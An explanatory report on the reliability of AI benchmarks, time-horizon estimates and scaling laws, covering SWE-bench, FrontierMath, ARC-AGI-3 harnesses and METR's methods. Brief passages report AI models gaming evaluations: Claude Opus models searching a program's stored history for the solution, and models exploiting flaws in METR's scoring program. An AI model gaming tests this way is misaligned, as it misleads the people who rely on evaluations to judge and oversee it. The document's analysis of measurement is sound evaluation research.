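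Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, though the AI-assisted review put the figure at only 4.1%. Machine Herald's *DeepSWE Benchmark Puts GPT-5.5 First, Exposes Systematic Grading Errors in SWE-Bench Pro* (2026), a machine-written news article, reports that the start-up Datacurve, which was promoting its own benchmark, found that SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong answers 8.5% of the time. Datacurve also caught Claude Opus models searching a program's stored history for the solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch deletes the later history from each program in that benchmark to prevent this. Even a patch that passes good tests may be unfit for use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject many patches that passed the tests.

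The broken tasks, excluding those with weak tests, would limit the score to about 75% by the engineers' count or 77% by the AI-assisted count. The best score was already 80.3%, so models must have passed some of those tasks too. The faults were in the benchmark from the beginning, so they cannot by themselves explain a 57-point rise. Newer models might have seen more of the solutions in training, but OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of this than on SWE-bench Verified.

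### FrontierMath before and after correction

A program checks the answers to FrontierMath's problems. Most of the problems are private, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) examines how many problems the models of October 2025 could solve with repeated attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Together, all the models Epoch AI had tested solved 57%.

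Epoch AI guessed that even many more attempts would leave this total below 70%. It assumed that up to 10% of the problems were faulty, and concluded that another 20% were probably beyond current models. As a check, it picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but every attempt failed.

Testing a model repeatedly on a problem can't show whether the problem is too hard or its answer key is wrong, because a wrong key makes a correct answer fail every time. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of its FrontierMath benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems, more than four times the rate it had earlier allowed for. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which leaves 338. Some problems that had seemed too hard for models were probably flawed. The corrections raised scores for all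 models but left their ranking much the same, according to Epoch AI notices collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

This matters for the AI Digest survey's near-exact forecast of 40%, because the result of 40.7% came from the uncorrected version. Many of the errors may not have stopped a correct answer from scoring. If all of them had, the same model would have solved about 70% of the sound problems:

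40.7 ÷ (100 − 42) ≈ 70%.

The true figure is between 40.7% and 70%. The respondents predicted the published score correctly, but they probably underestimated how good the best model was at this kind of mathematics.

The correction also makes scores harder to compare over time. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, up about 53 points since the end of 2025. By the same calculation, repairing the test could account for at most 30 of those points, so at least 23 came from better models or better testing.

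### One model, two scores

A sound test can give very different results depending on how testers run it. Brand and Denain found that DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their test software, or harness, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different one. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness and let models use more text, and scores improved significantly.

Elicitation affects scores even when the harness stays the same. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI raised GPT-5's text limit tenfold, and its score rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had exceeded the original limit on only 3% of problems, so part of the rise was probably chance. Epoch AI also found that a bug had kept the model at medium reasoning effort instead of the intended high setting. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 27% under the original limit.

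The largest differences appear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published results for GPT-6 Astra from two harnesses on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. The table, taken from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

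| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Every company's models use the same standard harness, in which the model has to keep notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it grows too long. The model did better with these features at no reasoning effort than without them at maximum effort.

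OpenAI had described the reason five weeks before the launch. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

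A forecast of 80% for September 2026 would have been 17 points too high under the standard harness and 20 points too low under the adapter. Both results are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI uses those features in its own products, so the adapter score is closer to what its customers get.

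Comparing scores from different harnesses can make progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large increase.

Other software can raise scores further by giving the model tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which got 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The model could write and run its own programs, and wrote 734 over 25 games. The people who set the human standard had no such tools. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the tools, because Strands Agents makes the software and the leaderboard uses a separate, semi-private set of games.

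### Five problems out of fifteen

A small test can leave the size of a gap uncertain. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, or 33%, while the LEAP experts' median forecast was 14%. If we treat the 15 problems as a random sample of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for the share GPT-5.2 could solve runs from roughly 15% to 58%.

The forecast of 14% lies just outside this range. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would solve at least five of 15 about once in 21 tries. A score this high is more likely when several models take the test and only the best result counts. With five equally able models and independent results, at least one would do this well 22% of the time. Real models tend to solve the same problems, so the true figure is lower, but chance could still explain much of this early miss.

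Chance is very unlikely to explain the 53% (eight of 15 problems) that Todd reports for the end of 2025. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would solve at least eight on about one in 2,650 tests of 15 problems.

Luck affects scores less on larger benchmarks. The same calculation gives a range of 67% to 91% for the 82% result on Cybench's 40 tasks, and 77% to 84% for the 80.9% result on SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. Both forecasts fall outside these ranges. The ranges matter when we use a score to judge a model's general ability, but they don't make a wrong forecast of the score any less wrong, because the forecasters were predicting results on those particular problems.

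### What corrections would do to the record

Known faults affect four of the five benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Likely effect of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Shrinks the overestimate, unless memory raised the score |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Turns a near-exact forecast into an underestimate |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | Widens the underestimate |
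| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | May turn a near-exact forecast into an underestimate |

The Cybench entry counts correct answers that Anthropic's grading had marked as wrong. The RE-Bench result came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

Correcting most of these faults would raise the observed scores, so they have hidden part of the forecasters' underestimate rather than created it. Training on test problems is the main fault that could inflate scores. To account for the whole Cybench miss, it would have to explain success on eight of the 40 tasks.

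Faulty problems also distort forecasts less than their number suggests, because they affect the scores that forecasters start from too. If models cannot pass 16% of a benchmark's problems, every score is 16% lower than it should be, and a forecaster who extends past growth can still predict the next score correctly. Faulty problems cause more trouble near the top of the scale, where scores stop rising while the models continue to improve. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was in that range, but the MATH forecast for 2022 was far below it, and faulty problems would only have made that year's result too low. The survey's worst miss was on AI revenue, which did not involve a benchmark.

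## How much does the time-horizon measure depend on its tasks and statistics?

METR's time-horizon estimates for the best models of early 2026 depend heavily on a small number of long tasks and on the curve METR fits to the results. A time horizon has no maximum in principle, so it should not saturate as a benchmark does, but METR has to calculate it from the tasks it has.

### From timed tasks to one number

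Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR calculates it in five steps:

1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest takes a person one second, and none takes more than 30 hours.
2. Baseliners do the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the successful times. If it has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates one.
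3. The model tries each task several times, typically eight. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that 20 similar tasks do not dominate the result.
5. METR repeats the calculation on random samples of the families, tasks and attempts. The spread of the answers gives a confidence interval.

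The curve in step 4 is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. METR chooses h and β separately for each model, to fit its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the predicted chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the odds in this model are (h/t)^β. Setting them to four and solving for t gives

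80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model can therefore have a shorter 50% horizon than another model but a longer 80% horizon. The table compares a flat curve with a steep one.

| | Flat curve (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Steep curve (h = 9 hours, β = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success on a 6-minute task | 95% | 99% |
| Predicted success on a 1-hour task | 82% | 89% |
| Predicted success on a 24-hour task | 40% | 28% |
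| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1.2 hours | 2.1 hours |

METR found almost exactly this difference when it counted every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours.

The fitting method gives great weight to failures on easy tasks. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success is penalized ten times as heavily as one where it predicts 50%, so a few careless mistakes on short tasks flatten the curve. A flatter curve also predicts more success on very long tasks, and the suite has too few of those to correct the prediction.

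Comparisons between models can have the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the latter about the same as for older models. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 was mainly better at longer tasks. That may be true, but a curve with two parameters cannot fit short and long tasks separately. METR notes that when a model does better on very long tasks, its 80% horizon can fall even if it does no worse on short ones.

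Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made the curves even flatter. The program subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, so the fitted slopes were too shallow. The mistake raised the 50% horizons of strong models, tended to lower those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### How firm is the figure for Claude Opus 4.6?

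After fixing the mistake, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change its results. It focused on Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was the longest at the time and therefore the most sensitive to such choices.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower (7 hours 11 minutes) |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
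| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 36% lower, but very uncertain |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often up to twice as high or half as high |

METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve. To compare them, it left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted results on that family from the rest. The best predictions came from giving every model the same slope, which suggests METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each one. With a common slope, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours.

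Opus 4.6's horizon is shorter on private tasks alone almost entirely because they exclude RE-Bench, whose problems are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of these problems, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of optimization problem. If so, success on a handful of similar tasks added almost five hours to its horizon.

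Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual baseliner times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they seem, because errors that make a task look longer also make it more likely to be in that group. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to lengths with no error. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. Three other curves gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after the same correction, so the choice of curve mattered much less. But METR warns against relying on these figures, because adding error sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

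These reductions overlap, so they can't be multiplied together. The reduced estimates also fall within the published confidence interval, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of what the model could not do. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

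METR also has to decide how to count attempts in which a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Suppose that on ten-hour tasks a model passes 50% of its attempts without cheating, passes 20% by cheating and fails 30%. If β is 0.6 and these tasks alone determine the curve, the 50% horizon depends on the counting rule as follows.

| Rule for cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
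|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 50% | 10 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 62.5% | 23 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | 41 hours |

Small changes in the success rate shift the time horizon more when the curve is flatter. METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each using a different rule for handling cheating.

### New tasks, faster growth

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, usually because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, so most of the new information about the best models depended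 on estimated task lengths.

The new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones.

| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
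| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Opus 4.5's time horizon was 54 times GPT-4's on the original task suite and 91 times on version 1.1, although neither model had changed. The doubling times since 2023 imply that horizons grow 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one. METR switched test software at the same time, but it attributes most of the changes in individual horizons to the new tasks and to chance.

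The new doubling time of 131 days lies just within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but more than two-thirds of the tasks in version 1.1 came from the old suite, some with changes. The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

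The doubling time since 2019 did not change, but this is a weak test of the new suite because both trends use the same values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

METR released its next suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and they did worse on it than on coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new horizons alongside a separate statistical index and robustness checks.

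The doubling time is now 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which lies between the two recent rates from version 1.1. Growth therefore still looks fast with longer tasks. These tasks should make it easier to find the upper limit of a strong model's ability, which was no longer possible with version 1.1. But if their estimated lengths are as uncertain as those in version 1.1, many could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

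### The critics' case

A new model's time horizon depends mainly on tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For the best models these were the long tasks, where METR had the least data. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in its original suite were eight hours or longer. The Decoder wrote that METR's test "only covers 14 samples", which is wrong for the whole suite but happens to match the number of these long tasks. Cotra notes that METR also had to guess more often how long the long tasks take.

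Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also criticises METR's choice of people to time, calling them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers. He thinks the tasks are so artificial that the results indicate almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's researchers had themselves listed ways their tasks differ from real work, such as being scored automatically and not involving other people or AI agents, and better statistics cannot remove these differences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that AI reaches 80% success inside OpenAI and Google only on much shorter tasks.

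Replying to critics in a post for METR, one of the original paper's main authors conceded much of their argument about precision. The author had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and acknowledged that top engineers would have finished the tasks faster than the baseliners. Using the arithmetic mean of successful times instead of METR's geometric mean would also have made the estimated task lengths about 25% longer. But the paper's main purpose was to measure growth over several years, and the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times have little effect on the trend.

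Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming the shape of the relationship. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

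If Fithian's finding is right, the time horizon exaggerated progress while the best models were crossing the flat stretch. Lee gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled every 6.3 months between the first two models and every 3.4 months between the last two. It grew faster after the flat stretch than during it, so the finding cannot explain the speed-up.

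Lee doubts that METR's data can show whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain. Even at the bottom of that model's confidence interval, the doubling time after o1 would be 4.7 months, which is still shorter than before, though o1's own horizon is uncertain too. METR's data are therefore stronger evidence for a speed-up since 2024 than for a further one in early 2026.

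### Level and growth rate

Some errors in the time-horizon measure multiply every model's horizon by roughly the same factor. For example, if METR's baseliners all work half as fast as the engineers a forecaster has in mind, every horizon is twice as long as it should be for those engineers, but the doubling time is still correct. Errors that affect short and long tasks differently, or weak and strong models differently, also change the growth rate.

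*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to test how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons and their doubling time. Its author is pseudonymous, and AI wrote most of the code. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as baseliners typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because when someone gives up after five hours, the task may take longer than that. METR leaves these attempts out because baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

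The analysis could not rule out that more skilled people did the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. Recent models' measured horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. The METR author acknowledges a similar problem, which his colleague Tom Cunningham raised. Most long tasks have only estimated lengths, so if researchers consistently guess too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

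Such an error in task lengths matters less over a long period. A 10,000-fold range of task lengths contains about 13 doublings, so if the longest tasks are twice as long as they should be relative to the shortest, the doubling time is wrong by about 8%. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled only about seven and a half times, so the same error, if it affects only the longest tasks, would make the doubling time wrong by about 13%.

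The importance of each kind of error depends on how far ahead someone is forecasting. The table shows how many months a model's 50% horizon would take to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, if the current doubling time continued.

| Doubling time | Starting at 6 hours | Starting at 12 hours | Starting at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 14 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 131 days | 21 months | 16 months | 12 months |
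| 196 days | 31 months | 24 months | 18 months |

If the true starting value is half the published one, the forecast date is one doubling time later, however distant the target. An error in the growth rate shifts the date further with every additional doubling. Starting from 12 hours, the choice between doubling times of 89 and 196 days changes the forecast date by about 13 months for a target of a month's work and 26 months for a year's work. The growth rate, including whether it will stay constant, is therefore the main concern for long-range forecasts.

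For forecasts of the next few months, the level of the horizon matters more. In spring 2026, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the longest 80% horizon to slightly more than double by the end of the year. According to METR, fitting a different reasonable curve can alone as much as double a recent model's 80% horizon. The result also depends on which models METR tests by the end of the year. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes new values, warns that METR may skip some releases. Scoring such a forecast on TH2 also requires knowing how much the change of suite altered the horizons of models that METR had already tested.

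## What happened when scaling laws and results disagreed?

Forecasts based on METR's doubling times extend a trend over time, while scaling laws make predictions from resources such as training compute. The best-known scaling law of 2020 was a poor guide for companies deciding how to use that compute, and researchers later traced the error mostly to how the original study counted parameters and trained small models. A harder problem to solve has been that laws that predict pretraining loss well often predict test scores badly and leave out much of what has improved models since.

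### A bigger model or more text?

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Its training data consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations. On a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model therefore has to halve the amount of text.

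Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put both powers at about 0.5. Ten times the compute therefore means about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the training tokens under Kaplan's rule, but about 3.2 times each under Hoffmann's. The difference grows with the compute budget. With 1,000 times the compute, the increases are about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens under Kaplan's rule, and about 32 times each under Hoffmann's.

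In the years between the two papers, developers mostly built larger models and kept the amount of text about the same.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their rule. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exams, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks.

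This result also helps explain one of the early forecast gaps. Steinhardt's forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022. If Gopher's 60.0% had still been the record, they would have been about three points too low instead of more than ten. Not all of Chinchilla's lead came from the new rule, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the training algorithm and slightly altered the mix of text. They also had only one pair of large models to compare. But companies had been using their compute badly, and the forecasters had to predict how well companies would use it as well as how much they would have.

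### Why the two rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's team used the same slow schedule for every model, timed for about 130 billion tokens. When they measured a model after far fewer tokens, its learning rate had hardly fallen. This made short training runs look less effective than they would have been with a schedule of the right length.

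Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and others with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result on two sets of web text and then corrected one part of the method at a time. The best model size grew as a power of compute, and the table shows the exponent.

| Method | RefinedWeb text | OpenWebText2 text |
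|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The top row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88. They knew their small models had trained with unsuitable settings, so they lowered the figure to 0.73 with a calculation meant to correct for this.

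When Kaplan's team estimated compute, they left out the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the last layer accounted for about 90% of the compute in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained.

The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team set it to 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its training should have ended long before the warm-up was over. Small models therefore needed a lot of extra text to get through the warm-up. Larger models needed little more than that, which made it look as if the best amount of text barely grew with compute.

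Kaplan's team also processed about half a million tokens at each step. At that rate, training the same small model on 100 million tokens would take only about 190 steps, probably too few to train it well. When Porian and colleagues chose the number of tokens per step and other settings separately for each model size, the power fell to about 0.5. They got this result with a constant learning rate, so Hoffmann's explanation was wrong even though his rule was about right.

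Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give more weight to how each team counted parameters. Kaplan's team excluded the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. They had a reason for this, since models with different numbers of layers then followed a single neat trend. But the embedding makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Pearce and Song describe the relationship, for the models that Hoffmann's team used, as

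total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N is Kaplan's count.

| Kaplan's count | Total parameters | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 4.5% |
| 100 billion | 100.2 billion | 0.2% |

Between the first and third rows, Kaplan's count rises 1,000-fold while the total rises only 182-fold, so the best model size appears to grow faster than it does. Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann's law was true and used it to simulate training models in Kaplan's size range. When they analysed the simulated results with Kaplan's count, they got a power of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five real models, none with more than 5 million parameters, and got 0.49 with the total count and 0.74 with Kaplan's.

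These studies reach the same answer but differ on how much each fault contributed. In Porian's experiments on RefinedWeb, correcting the compute count accounts for 0.13 of the total fall of 0.34, although that share would probably differ if the corrections were made in another order. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. The amount of tuning mattered far more. With four combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible in their small models, while with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The parameter-counting result does not directly contradict Pearce and Song, because two ways of counting can both predict loss well and still lead to different recommended model sizes.

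All of these faults affect small models most. Kaplan's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and his rule describes models up to that size fairly well if one counts parameters and trains models as his team did. It failed when developers applied it to models a hundred times larger. Both teams theorized that the best model size grows as a power of compute. The faults were mainly in auxiliary assumptions, for example that the embedding was too small to matter and that the same warm-up suited every model.

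### A mistake in the new law

Hoffmann's team estimated the power in three ways. They took the best model at each level of compute from their training curves, which gave 0.50. They compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets and found the size with the lowest loss at each, which gave 0.49. And they fitted an equation to the final losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text. For a fixed amount of compute, the best model size is the one at which 1% more parameters would reduce the first of these two terms by as much as 1% less text would increase the second. That size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), which is 0.5 if α and β are equal.

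The equation gave 0.46, which is close to the other two results but implies about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, compared with about 20 for the other methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. They fitted the same equation to these points and got 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter.

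Hoffmann's team had given an uncertainty range of only 0.454 to 0.455, which was one clue that something was wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range so narrow would need about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500. A lead author on Hoffmann's team confirmed that the program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that it stopped before finding the best fit. For Gopher's budget, the faulty equation recommends 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, while the corrected one recommends about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what Hoffmann's team chose for Chinchilla.

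Even the corrected figure is approximate. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the curves that Hoffmann's team fitted at fixed budgets. Its new fit of the equation to 217 of the team's smaller runs gives a power of about 0.57. Hoffmann's team had also noticed that the best size seemed to grow more slowly at high budgets, which would put the power below 0.5 for the largest models. These differences are smaller than the one between Kaplan and Hoffmann, but they could still matter when extrapolating over a factor of 1,000.

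The corrected equation shows what was wrong with Gopher.

| | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. A forecaster could not have worked out from the scaling-law equation alone whether the gain would be one point, 7.6 or 20.

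### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Test scores can look even harder to predict from loss. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size do no better than chance, while larger ones do well. They called these abilities emergent. If abilities really appear this way, researchers can't use small models to predict what the next large one will be able to do.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If mistakes on different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. In the table, each model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one above it.

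| Accuracy on each step | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.00001% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably score zero or close to it, and the next three would seem to have acquired a new ability, even though accuracy on each step improved gradually across all five. A forecaster who measured accuracy on each step could have predicted the scores of the last two models by extending the trend from the first three.

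One objection to this reply is that people often care about the whole answer, since a proof with one wrong step is invalid. For them, the jump from 0.6% to 60% is a real change in what the system can be used for, however accuracy on the individual steps changed.

The calculation also depends on how mistakes cluster, which a forecaster may not know even if they know how common mistakes are. If a model with 90% accuracy per step made all its mistakes in the same tenth of its answers, it would get 90% of its answers completely right instead of 35%. And a smooth measure found after the jump doesn't help someone who had to make the forecast before it.

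Changing the metric does not always remove the jump either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later research in which some improvements stayed "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics. On other tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, or scores fall and then recover. All-or-nothing scoring can hide steady improvement, but it cannot explain these declines. Schaeffer's reply therefore explains some sudden abilities and gives forecasters a good reason to use metrics that award partial credit, but it does not make test scores predictable in general.

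### How well does loss predict test scores?

Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks to find out how common the irregular cases are. In the best case, a simple formula predicts a model's score on a task from its loss, and a forecaster can fit the formula to small models and extend it to large ones. The formula fit closely on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, rose suddenly or fell as loss improved.

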